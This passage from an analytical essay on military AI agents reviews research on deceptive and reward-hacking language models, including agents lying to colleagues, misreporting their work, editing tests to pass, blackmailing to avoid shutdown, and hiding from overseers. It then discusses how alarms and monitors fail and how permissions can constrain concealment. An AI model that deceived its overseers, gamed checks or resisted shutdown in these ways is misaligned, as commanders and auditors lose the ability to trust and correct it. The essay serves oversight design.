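These results offer some hope that a model could learn to deceive an enemy without becoming dishonest toward its commander. An armed force can truthfully tell the model that deceiving the enemy is permitted, within legal limits, and this permission might work as it did for Anthropic.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides some evidence from customer service. Its benchmark checks that a model knows what a customer is owed, then gives it a reason to deny the claim. Extra training that rewarded successful deception made the model's lies more effective but not more frequent when it had an incentive to lie. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time when their training instructions included a particular line, and almost never after the researchers removed it.

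But permission can also become a trigger for misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues trained models with inoculation prompts and found that they behaved well on ordinary questions. The broader misconduct returned when the instructions contained the permission again. It also returned with harmless instructions of a similar form, and even with some that meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

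Suppose a navy trains its agent with the line "You are authorized to deceive the target of this mission." Before an inspection, an officer adds, "You are not authorized to deceive the inspector." If the agent reacts as these models did, the second line could prompt it to deceive the inspector, because it resembles the first. A unit would therefore be unwise to assume that a clear prohibition can only help, although nobody appears to have tested this with military orders, and the experiments used small, artificial training sets.

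Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide the problem in a similar way. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The resulting model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when it was instructed to format its answers like code. An agent trained partly on deception missions might likewise pass an ordinary honesty test but fail one that looks like a mission.

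Teaching the model doctrine beforehand may not solve this. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak of reward hacking approvingly and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than those of models that had not read the documents. The documents added a new association without reliably breaking the existing one between cheating and bad character. Deception is also associated with bad character, so a model that can recite the rules on lawful deception may still become misaligned by practicing it.

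### Replications that found less spread

The UK AI Security Institute had more trouble reproducing Anthropic's result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models from two families. The models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but their other misconduct varied widely. In one of the worst runs, a model framed a human colleague for a compliance violation in 65 percent of tests, though its average across all the tests was only 12.8 percent.

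Golechha and colleagues' trials of inoculation prompting were inconclusive. An instruction that asked the model to cheat produced the highest average misalignment, which seems to contradict Anthropic's findings. In the comments below the post, one of the researchers agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide margins of error make it hard to conclude much.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that cheating on training tasks barely spread to other misconduct. They trained the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on many kinds of programming tasks, without first teaching them how to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and once learned to replace a basic system program with one that always reported success. Yet both models showed almost no misconduct on Anthropic's six tests for it, except on one test that Kimi sometimes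 failed even before the training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character.

Researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation, telling a model that reward hacking was evil while still rewarding the hacking. An armed force would be doing roughly the same if it took a model with strict honesty rules and rewarded it for fooling people. The model soon ignored the warning, but its other conduct did not get worse.

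| Study | Models | Did cheating spread to other misconduct? | Did permission help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Claude | Yes, consistently | Yes |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Sometimes | Unclear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS | Hardly at all | Not tested, but a ban did no harm |

The danger may be smaller than published results suggest. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post claimed that several teams had tried privately to produce this kind of spread, failed, and published nothing. But both models in the post became broadly misaligned when trained directly on bad examples. The training method seems to matter a lot, and a commander who receives a finished model may not know which method its developer used.

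### Agents that misled colleagues for their user

None of those experiments asked a model to mislead one group of people while it worked for another. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) came closer. In its simulated company, four employees let AI agents divide up the team's work over Slack. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had each told a colleague in confidence that they would not work with Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. The agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons. Alice's agent could invent one, reveal her secret, refuse to explain, or give in.

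Of 140 agents running on seven open models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those misled the others, though nobody had told them to lie. Forty-one made a false claim, such as saying that Alice was well prepared for a task she had privately said she would fail. The other 66 said something true instead of giving the real reason.

Before making the claim, 20 of the 41 acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was false, and 18 of those then argued themselves out of the doubt. In a stricter version of the test, the instruction "never lie" only reduced the number of false claims from 30 to 28 among 100 agents, though fewer of the agents admitted to themselves that the claims were false.

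An order to keep a secret can also encourage lying. With no confidentiality instruction, 71 percent of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, and 38 percent deceived nobody. With a strong instruction, only 1 percent revealed this, but the share that deceived nobody also fell, to 21 percent. An agent in a special access program would be under a much stronger order to keep secrets. It could answer an uncleared colleague with "I can't discuss that", but these results suggest that many agents would make something up.

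In one variation, Taraz and colleagues gave Alice's agent a ready-made excuse by letting it accept a movable appointment that clashed with Bob's meeting. GPT-5.6 Sol had made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main test, but it used the appointment as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, her agent usually offered to move the appointment. The comparison is imperfect because the excuse test had a stricter confidentiality instruction. Kimi K3 also showed the opposite pattern, deceiving in every main run but rarely using the excuse. Even so, giving an agent a cover story might affect how often it deceives as well as how often it gets caught.

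*DecepEval* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compares neutral and altered versions of 1,532 professional tasks and finds that pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict all raise deception rates in nine leading models, including models that rarely deceive without them.

The agents in *Trilemma* could be frank with the person they served. One told Carol that it had posted nothing because her only honest reason was a secret. Another noticed that it had made a false claim, left the claim in place because it was useful, and admitted this only to Alice. A commander would want roughly this behavior from an agent with a cover story.

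But Alice also had a manager, Mary, whose agent was overseeing the work. One agent falsely told Mary that a colleague had promised to support Alice. Mary was on Alice's side in every ordinary sense, but an agent that serves only Alice may treat Mary as one more person to persuade. A military agent could likewise be honest with its commander and still mislead the auditor who checks the commander's work.

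### Agents that misreport their own work

Agents sometimes also mislead the person they serve. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 tasks in which something was wrong, such as a broken tool or a mismatched source of information. Some agents concealed their failure and did something else without reporting it. Telling them not to do this helped only a little.

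Developers have reported similar behavior in system cards, where they publish a model's test results. According to CNAS, OpenAI tested GPT-5 in 2025 on conversations typical of real use. The model sometimes invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not, even though its reasoning indicated that these statements were false. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally changed a programming test to make its work appear successful, even when instructed not to. These models were about a year old by November 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse.

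Progress since then has been uneven. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

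Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The original Wall Street Journal story did not name the evaluations, and without their names or the rates of deception, outsiders cannot tell how often the model deceived its users.

OpenAI had also made the model less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits and still have it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. A navy would face the same difficulty with its patrol boat, which has to keep working through long periods without contact but still obey a recall.

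### Whom a model may mislead

Anthropic's published principles for its models appear to leave little room for a military persona. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with," which includes the militia member who believes he is talking to a spare-parts dealer. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines for particular kinds of work, but says that these should never conflict with the constitution.

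Claude can still argue as a devil's advocate or speak as a character. Anthropic calls such statements performative assertions, and the blogger thezvi discusses them in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. A user who asks for a villain's speech knows that the words are not Claude's own. The militia member has no such knowledge, so the role-play exception would not obviously cover him.

OpenAI relies on a chain of command. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model should follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, together with applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on the model, and users. This helps the agent decide whose orders to follow, but it doesn't by itself determine whom the agent may mislead when following them. The chain includes neither the militia nor an inspector who reads the agent's reports but never gives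 it instructions, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

A commander would want a rule between these two, under which the agent may mislead the target of an approved mission but never its own supervisors. Such a rule is harder to learn than a general ban on lying, because the agent has to correctly identify each person it deals with, and some of them will be hiding who they are.

The published rules may not apply to a model tuned for an armed force, and the public may never see the rules for that version.

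### Whose idea the deception was

When an agent misleads its own side, the fault may lie with the agent, its orders or the person who gave them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes a model that has the wrong aims from one that misunderstands its task or follows malicious instructions from a third party. Its example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

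An agent with aims of its own might hide a mistake to avoid being replaced. In June 2025, Anthropic tested leading models in a simulated company where a model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The models regularly blackmailed him. If the boat's agent had such an aim, clearer orders would not remove it.

The more ordinary danger is that an agent will read its orders too broadly. An officer who tells the agent to let nobody know about the sensor probably doesn't mean to include the inspector with access to the program, but the agent might take the words literally. The agents in the UK test that invented people to press a software maintainer were also trying to finish an assigned task, as were the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The officer could prevent his agent's error by naming the inspector as an exception, but the test agents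 show that this is only a partial remedy, since nobody can list every exception in advance.

An outsider can also impersonate the commander. A militia member who suspects the spare-parts dealer might send him a forged order from headquarters to delete his records. The agent would then deceive its own side because it believed it was following orders.

An obedient agent could also help conceal misconduct when the order is genuine. Lieutenant Colonel Duncan, who ran the Yellow Fruit company, needed false receipts to hide what he had done with the Army's money. An AI agent with no aims of its own could have written them in seconds if he had told it that they were part of the cover. Tests of whether an agent schemes against its user would not reveal this weakness, because the agent would be doing what its user wanted. A general reluctance to lie would offer some protection, but training for military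 deception might weaken it.

An agent that reports its commander at the first suspicion would cause a different problem. It may see only part of an operation, so it could mistake a lawful deception for fraud. CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing among the possible forms of misalignment.

### How much the tests can tell a commander

Critics have reasonably objected that the blackmail scenario was contrived. The model found the secret, the threat and the opportunity in a handful of emails, and Anthropic's researchers accepted that these would rarely occur together in real life. CNAS notes that misconduct has so far been worse in experiments than in actual use. *Trilemma* is similarly limited because all its results come from one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues say that their rates do not measure how often a model deceives in general. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests when agents scheme voluntarily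 and how well they scheme with guidance, but another AI model invents the results of their actions.

Artificial tests can also make a model look better behaved than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time on some evaluations, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with test awareness, the model misbehaved more. A military agent has even more reason to suspect a test, because exercises and false information are a normal part of its work.

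Rare misconduct is difficult to find by testing. Suppose an agent misuses a concealment tool on one mission in 1,000. A test of 100 missions has about a 90 percent chance of finding no misuse, but a navy that runs 10,000 missions a year should expect about ten cases. Even 300 test missions without misuse would give reasonable confidence only that the rate is below 1 percent, and only if the tests resemble real missions.

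No published experiment appears to have given an agent military concealment tools and measured whether it used them against its supervisors. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give the boat's agent a cover story for the harbor office, arrange for it to make an embarrassing mistake at sea, and see what it tells its commander and an inspector. They would run the same mission without the cover story for comparison. CNAS has called on the government to build realistic test environments for national security work, and researchers could use one to run this experiment without a real boat.

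## Telling mission concealment from concealment aimed at friendly monitors

Researchers who ran that experiment would have to decide which of the agent's false statements to count as misconduct. Its orders authorized the false survey report it gave the harbor office, but did not authorize it to give the commander a false account of its mistake. US rules already make a similar distinction, although they were written for people.

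### Two existing rules

The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a field manual for planners, forbids planning or executing any deception that targets, misleads or tries to influence the US government, Congress, the public or the news media. Legal staff review every deception for possible influence on these groups. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have a nearly identical ban for all the services, but their list leaves out the US government. This difference matters for the oversight of AI agents because a Pentagon inspector general is part of the government but not of Congress, the public or the news media.

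A workable reading of the Army's ban is that planners may not aim a deception at their own government and must limit any accidental effect on it. A literal reading would also protect the harbor office, whose staff work for the government and believe the boat's cover story. But the same manual refers to "unwitting participants" in deceptions, so the ban cannot mean that nobody in government may ever believe something false. The manual's summary of the Pentagon's law-of-war rules also supports the first reading, since those rules bar *intentionally* misleading Congress, the public or the media. The public texts don't settle the matter, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that some of the more specific instructions are classified.

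The other rule, on secrecy, comes from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which forbade officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The order appears to be still in force, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* linked to it in September 2026 as the basis of the current classification system.

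An official may still classify an embarrassing fact if its release would damage national security in a way he can identify or describe. Suppose the patrol boat hits a fishing boat while using its secret sensor. The navy may classify the sensor's range, but it may not classify the collision just to avoid embarrassment. The order requires officials to mark which parts of a document are classified, so an honest official could protect the range and leave the rest of the accident report open.

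Anyone with authorized access who believes a classification is improper is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must provide an impartial review and protect the challenger from retribution. But reviewers can examine only a small share of what the government classifies. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, which carry an existing secret into a new document. The government has published no overall count since then because the agencies' data were too poor.

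An AI agent would make another derivative classification decision each time it summarized a secret mission. The Pentagon's October pilot is also meant to help with original classification decisions. The memo that ordered it, described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, calls for a limited automated tool within 180 days, by early April 2027. The tool would have no career to protect, but it could learn to conceal mistakes from past decisions in which officials hid their own. Someone should check how it classifies reports of AI failures in particular.

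Both rules depend partly on purpose, which is hard to prove. An official can give a security reason for hiding a mistake, and an agent can write one in its reasoning. It also helps to ask questions that someone can answer from files and interviews.

### Five tests for a single act

1. Who is the intended audience? Army planners have to distinguish the enemy decision maker they want to deceive from the conduits that inform him. A harbor clerk whose gossip reaches an enemy spy may be a conduit. An inspector who asks for the boat's log is neither.
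2. Who authorized it? An Army deception plan needs approval from two levels above the command that wrote it, so a battalion's plan goes past its brigade to the division. For an AI agent, the approval should come before the act and from someone other than the agent.
3. Which friendly monitor still knows? The answer should be a particular person or office with the power to stop the act. An unread file in an archive does not count.
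4. Does that knowledge reach the monitor by a route the agent does not control? If the commander knows only what the agent told him, he may not know what happened.
5. Will the act be disclosed later? Army planners write a termination plan that covers when to release information about the deception. The plan may include a cover story for people who ask questions afterward, so the test here is whether reviewers with access will learn the truth, even if the public does not.

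The deception event schedule that Army planners already keep would help with several of these tests. It numbers each planned event and records what will happen, when and where, and who controls it. If an agent's false message matches event 14, for example, a reviewer can quickly see why the agent sent it, but a false message that matches no event on the schedule needs an explanation.

The following three acts, all invented, involve the agent that poses as a spare-parts dealer to watch a militia.

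In the first, the dealer tells a militia member that he will be away buying stock on the 20th. This is false, but it is part of the approved plan.

In the second case, the agent promises a trucker $2,000 that it has no authority to offer. It then deletes the promise from the log before its commander's Friday review.

In the third, the agent leaves a trucker's name out of its evening summary for the watch officer. The agent has a standing order to protect its sources that doesn't specify from whom. A separate recorder saves the full conversation to an archive, which a reviewer opens every three months.

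| Test | False trip | Deleted promise | Missing name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended audience | The militia | The commander | An enemy who might steal the summary, or the watch officer |
| Authorization | The approved plan | None | A standing order that doesn't mention the watch officer |
| Monitor who knows | The operator | Nobody | Nobody yet |
| Independent route | The unit reads the dealer's account itself | None | The recorder |
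| Later disclosure | In the mission file | None, if the deletion works | At the next quarterly review |

The false trip is proper, but the deleted promise is not. The missing name is harder to judge, because the agent may be protecting a source as ordered or hiding him from an officer who needs to know about him. The officer's next step is to have someone with access open the archive that evening. The officer can also check past summaries. The innocent explanation is plausible if the agent has left out every source's name since its first day, but less plausible if it began doing so the day after the officer questioned its payments to this trucker.

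Judging an act by how many tests it passes would be a mistake. A commander's approval does not excuse a lie to an inspector general, because the ban on deceiving the government binds the commander too. If the dealer tells the militia an unapproved lie, the agent has exceeded its orders but has not evaded oversight, as long as the unit can see the message.

An act can also pass all five tests when the commander is the wrongdoer. He can authorize it, know about it, read an independent record of it and name himself as the person to whom it will be disclosed. So for serious matters, the monitor in the third test has to be someone who does not work for him.

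### Why ordinary alarms weaken

A reviewer can't apply five tests to everything an agent does, so a unit needs alarms to flag the acts worth examining. Many alarms respond to signs of concealment, such as encrypted traffic, a new account or a missing record. These alarms work well only where honest agents rarely conceal anything.

Let *p* be the share of tasks in which an agent evades its supervisors, *d* the chance that evasion sets off the alarm, and *f* the chance that an honest task does. The chance that an alarm is a sign of real evasion is

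P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose evasion occurs in 1 task in 1,000 and sets off the alarm 90 percent of the time. In an office where 1 percent of honest tasks also set it off, about 8 percent of alarms come from evasion. In a secret unit where 60 percent of honest tasks involve some concealment and so set it off, the figure falls to about 0.15 percent. The table shows the same calculation for 100,000 tasks, of which 100 involve evasion. Its last row is for a narrower alarm that reacts only when an agent hides something from a named overseer. This alarm detects 80 percent of evasions, and 0.5 percent of honest tasks set it off.

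| Alarm | Evasions detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any concealment, in an ordinary office | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Any concealment, in a secret unit | 90 | 59,940 | 0.15% |
| Hiding from a named overseer, in a secret unit | 80 | 500 | 14% |

Making the general alarm more sensitive would hardly help the secret unit. Even if it caught all 100 evasions, the chance that any given alarm was a real evasion would rise only to 0.17 percent, because the false alarms come from honest work and would continue. The narrower alarm misses ten more evasions, but it raises only 580 alarms. Staff with time to investigate that many would find 80 evasions. If they instead investigated 580 of the general alarm's 60,030 alarms, chosen at random, they should expect to find about one.

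The event schedule can narrow the search further. Suppose that 95 percent of the honest acts behind these 580 alarms appear on the schedule, and that 10 percent of the evasions seem to match something on it. Setting aside every act that matches leaves 25 honest acts and 72 evasions, so about three in four of the remaining cases are evasions. However, this misses eight more evasions, and the method fails if the agent can add events to the schedule.

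The narrower alarm depends on knowing what each overseer is entitled to see. If it also went off whenever an agent properly withheld something from an official without access, its false alarm rate might rise from 0.5 to 5 percent, and the chance that an alarm means evasion would drop from 14 to 1.6 percent. These results also depend on the invented rate of evasion. If only one task in 100,000 involved evasion, about 0.16 percent of the narrower alarm's alerts would be correct, even with a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent.

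People stop reacting to an alarm that is usually false. The U.S. Army gives an example from February 1942, when three German warships, the *Scharnhorst*, the *Gneisenau* and the *Prinz Eugen*, escaped from the French port of Brest. The Germans had jammed British radar sites at the same time every day until the operators took the interference for an atmospheric disturbance. When the ships left under cover of the jamming, the operators dismissed it, though it should have been a strong warning.

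The Germans set out to train the operators this way. In a secret unit, honest missions could have the same effect on security staff without anyone intending it.

The Army manual adds that people often miss a series of small changes even when the total is large. If an agent's mission reports became 1 percent shorter every week, nobody would notice the weekly change, but after a year the reports would be about 41 percent shorter. A reviewer can catch this by comparing new reports with those from the agent's first month instead of the previous week's.

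### Exercises that deceive the defenders

Banks regularly let hired attackers deceive their own security staff, and they have worked out how to do it without losing control. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU* framework sets out the method. Outside specialists called red-team testers try to compromise a bank's critical functions as a real attacker would. The bank's defenders, the blue team, do not know that a test is under way.

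Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, which it manages with a separate team at the public authority that oversees it. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the bank discusses the control team's membership with the authority's test manager, so it does not choose the members entirely on its own. According to an unofficial *TIBER-EU TLPT Glossary*, the control team can halt the test if needed. The European Union (2025) has since drafted its own rules for such tests in the financial sector to mirror the TIBER-EU framework, so the arrangement is no longer limited to central bank guidance.

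If the defenders detect the testers, they will probably treat the intrusion as a real attack and report it to their superiors. The control team normally lets them, since the test also measures how well the bank responds. The team steps in when the response could do real damage or draw in outsiders unnecessarily, for example if the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or call the police.

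The defenders learn about the test afterward. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), they write their own account, with a timeline and a root-cause analysis. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), they also work with the attackers in the closing phase. If a tester left a break-in out of his report, the defenders' records could contradict him.

These exercises complicate the first of the five tests because the testers deceive friendly monitors. The deception is acceptable because each exercise does well on the other four. The bank has authorized it, the control team and the authority know about it, the defenders' alarms provide information that the testers do not control, and everyone compares notes at the end. Deceiving friendly monitors can therefore be acceptable, but only if the exercise does very well on the other tests.

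A military unit could handle alarms about its AI agents in a similar way. Suppose an analyst sees the dealer's agent sending data through an anonymous connection. She knows nothing about the mission, so she reports the traffic as she would any other intrusion. Her report goes to an officer who has the event schedule and can tell her whether to keep investigating. She doesn't have to learn the secret or take the agent's word that the traffic is legitimate.

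The comparison has limits. A bank's test has a planned end, whereas a secret mission may go on for years, and the informed officers may change jobs before it ends. The bank can also inspect its computers afterward, but a unit cannot inspect the enemy network where its agent has been working.

### An enemy inside friendly networks

Suppose the patrol boat is in port when its agent notices someone copying files from the navy server that holds its log. The agent concludes that an enemy has broken in and starts adding false entries to mislead the intruder. The commander's staff read the same log, so they now see the false entries too.

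False data on a friendly network can be a legitimate deception. The U.S. Army describes deceptions that use false servers, imitation traffic, false stored data, and even an invented weakness that draws the enemy's attention. Planners also have to keep these deceptions from interfering with other work on the network.

The agent's false log entries are defensible only if someone on its own side promptly gets the true ones. The agent could phone the duty officer, who could collect the true log from the boat's separate recorder. If it waited for the next scheduled report, the staff would rely on false information until then. If it told nobody because the enemy might be listening, it would fail the third test even if the threat were real.

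The intruder may also be an inspector. Someone investigating the boat's crew might copy the log without warning them, and to the agent this could look the same as a theft. If the agent responds with false entries, it deceives a friendly monitor while believing it is deceiving an enemy. Network security staff should therefore try to identify the intruder before the agent gives him false entries. They can check the server's access records and ask the inspector general's office more easily than the agent can.

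An agent with something to hide could invent the intruder as an excuse. Finding no trace of a break-in counts against the agent but does not prove that it lied, because a skilled intruder may leave none. It matters more whether the agent told anybody at the time, because an agent that first mentions the intruder when asked about the false entries is harder to believe.

An agent may suspect that its monitor is the leak, and Hanssen's career at the FBI shows that such a suspicion can be right. The agent can then report to a different monitor, such as a counterintelligence officer, but the suspicion doesn't justify reporting to no one.

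### A monitor without access

An inspector who has no access to the mission asks the boat's agent why its fuel use is so high for a seabed survey. The agent can refuse to answer and refer him to an office that has access, or it can give him a false explanation, such as a fouled propeller.

A referral withholds information, but the inspector still knows that his question is open and who can answer it, whereas a false explanation leads him to close the file. A referral is therefore a much safer answer to an official inquiry, and it avoids a likely breach of the Army's ban on misleading the government.

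If the program's existence is secret, the referral is a risk because it shows the inspector that there is something he isn't allowed to know. A unit can reduce this risk by referring routine questions the same way as sensitive ones. If every fuel query about every boat goes to one office, the referral reveals very little.

The office should send an auditor's question to an auditor with access to the program. The program's security officer may know all about the sensor but be unable to judge whether the fuel bill is legitimate, and the third test is more convincing if the monitor who knows the secret can do the same job as the one who doesn't. The office should also keep the question on file. If five inspectors ask about the boat's fuel in a year, the cleared auditor needs to know that, even if each of them accepted the referral.

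Obama's order gives the inspector little help because only authorized holders of information have the right to challenge its classification, and he is not one. The cleared auditor is an authorized holder, so she can bring a challenge if she thinks the program is hiding waste instead of a sensor.

### Effects that somebody foresaw

Suppose the boat transmits a false position to mislead an enemy patrol, and a friendly coast station receives it too. The agent knew this would happen but did not intend to mislead the station. The Army tells commanders to assess a deception's unintended effects before they approve it, so the effect on the station is still part of the decision.

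The two kinds of concealment can often be distinguished by whether the deception would still work if the friendly observer knew the truth. The enemy patrol would be just as wrong about the boat's position if the coast station's duty officer knew the real one. Telling him would do almost no harm to the mission, apart from the small risk that he leaks it. If an agent resists telling him and can't explain how doing so would harm the mission, it may have intended to mislead him too. By contrast, an agent that hides its overspending from the commander gains nothing unless he believes the false figure.

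Online deception is harder to contain, because Americans can read a message meant for a foreign militia. According to *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine*, Major Jeffrey Hill, the lead author of the Marine Corps' deception doctrine, described "strict, strict guidelines" meant to keep such messages from reaching the US population at all.

A series of choices can reveal more about what an agent wanted than a single choice can. Suppose that on ten occasions the agent can choose between two deceptions that serve the mission equally well, but one also gives its monitors false information. An agent that doesn't care about the difference would pick the one that misleads its monitors about half the time, and would have only about a 1 percent chance of picking it nine or more times.

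This is a reason to investigate, though not proof. If a navy checked 100 agents in this way and none had a preference between the two options, it should still expect about one to look suspicious by chance. The options may also be less equal than the reviewer thinks. For example, the deception that misleads the coast station may use a stronger transmitter, which would make it more likely to reach the enemy as well. Somebody who understands the mission would need to judge whether the agent had a good reason to prefer it.

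## Writing permissions that keep concealment tools away from oversight channels

Reviewers have less need to guess at an agent's motives if it was never able to use its concealment tools against its own side. A unit can partly ensure this before the mission by specifying in the agent's permissions what it may hide and from whom. Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in ordinary software, where a program needs some power to do its job and can do damage with any power beyond that.

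Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the NSA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In one example involving concealment, an organization uses an AI agent to install security patches and lets it change files almost anywhere on the organization's devices. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and, in the same request, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the network's defenders lose records they would need to trace an intrusion.

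### Three principles from security engineering

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Installing patches doesn't require changing firewall logs, so the agent should not have had that access. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, applies the same principle when he says he would not give an agent his own privileges, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

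The unit also has to limit a concealment tool's audience. The agent that poses as a spare-parts dealer needs to mislead a militia, but never its own finance office. An order not to mislead the office works only if the agent obeys it. To avoid relying on obedience, the unit can give the dealer's account a connection that reaches only the truckers' forum, so that the agent cannot write to the finance office as the dealer.

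Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive action so that no person or program can complete it alone. The agencies would hold every request to delete logs until a human reviews and approves it. One office could request a persona, another create it and a third keep the record of its use, whereas Carl Force, the corrupt drug agent, did all three jobs for the persona French Maid.

Two AI agents that split a job may be less independent than they appear. The Pentagon is testing agents that automate parts of its approval process for new software, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. If one of them helped approve an agent built on the same model, the two might share a fault.

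A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The employee in the patching example lacked permission to delete the firewall logs, so he got the agent to do it. Least privilege would have prevented that, but it can't fully protect an agent that needs its concealment tools for the mission.

Suppose the dealer's agent is allowed to make secret payments to informants, and a supply officer asks it to pay a friend of his "for the mission". The officer has no authority to make secret payments. If the payment system checks only that the request comes from the right agent, it will pay the friend. It should also check who asked for the payment, under which mission, and whether the payee is on the approved list.

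The system has to make this check for every payment. The agencies warn that an authorization checked only at startup can go stale, and an attacker can then exploit it. They also note that when a trusted agent carries out someone else's request, the audit log looks legitimate. A log of the supply officer's payment would show the usual agent, account and secrecy.

### A permission for one mission

Suppose an army's cyber unit wants an AI agent to enter the network of a company that supplies fuel to the enemy and copy its delivery schedule. A hurried officer writes that the agent "may take all measures necessary to avoid detection." This wording would allow the agent to hide from the company's security staff, but also from its own watch officer and from an auditor who asks about the server bill.

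A better permission would let a reviewer settle most of the five tests for a single act from documents written before the mission. It might have eight clauses:

1. **Audience.** "The agent may hide its activity from the fuel company's staff and security systems, and may give them false information." It may refer anyone else to the watch officer, but it may not tell them anything false. This prevents the agent from treating a forgotten inspector as an enemy, because the officer doesn't have to list every exception.
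2. **Tools.** "The agent may use personas 14 and 15 and relay server 3." The relay is the last friendly machine that the agent's traffic passes through. The personas come from a registry that the agent can read only in part and cannot edit. This prevents the agent from inventing a persona of its own and adding it to the list afterward.
3. **Period.** "This permission runs from 06:00 on March 1 to 06:00 on March 15." The passwords and keys then stop working. CNAS warns that a misaligned model might quietly store credentials to preserve its ability to act later, and expiry would make its hidden copies useless. The servers have to enforce the deadline, since an agent that wanted to keep a tool could ignore its own calendar.
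4. **Issuing office.** "The cover office issues the tools at the mission commander's request." The commander cannot change the terms alone, which prevents him or the agent from approving their own requests.
5. **Monitor.** "The watch officer receives the agent's plans and may stop it at any time. An auditor who does not work for the commander may read all records." The watch officer prevents a mission that nobody is following. The auditor provides a check if the commander is the wrongdoer.
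6. **Recorder.** "The relay copies all traffic to a recorder that the records office runs." The agent has no account on the recorder, so it cannot delete or rewrite what it sent. Sealed records would also reveal later changes by the office's own staff.
7. **Silence.** "The agent may stop reporting between 22:00 and 04:00. Its next report is due at 04:15." If none arrives by 04:45, the relay blocks everything except reports and stop orders. This prevents an unexplained absence from passing as caution. An irreversibility budget could limit what the agent does in the meantime.
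8. **Closing.** "By March 22, the cover office retires the personas, and the unit gives the auditor a list of all false information the agent left behind." This prevents a false record from misleading friendly staff years later.

The agencies recommend several of the same measures for civilian agents. They want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and they want staff to keep a trusted registry and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, and isolated environments where agents cannot write to logs. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

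Software outside the agent can enforce most of the fuel mission's clauses. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommends that arrangement because "you can't expect the model to protect itself," MeriTalk reported. The audience clause is the hardest to enforce this way. The relay can block messages to friendly offices that have nothing to do with the mission, but it has to let the agent's reports through to the watch officer, and it can't distinguish false reports from true ones.

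### A supervisor with one source

Safety engineers can study this weakness with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats supervision as a loop. A controller, such as the watch officer, makes a decision, and an actuator carries it out on the controlled process, which here includes the agent. A sensor reports back to the controller. The controller's picture of the process comes from these reports, so a false report can lead even a careful controller to make a dangerous decision.

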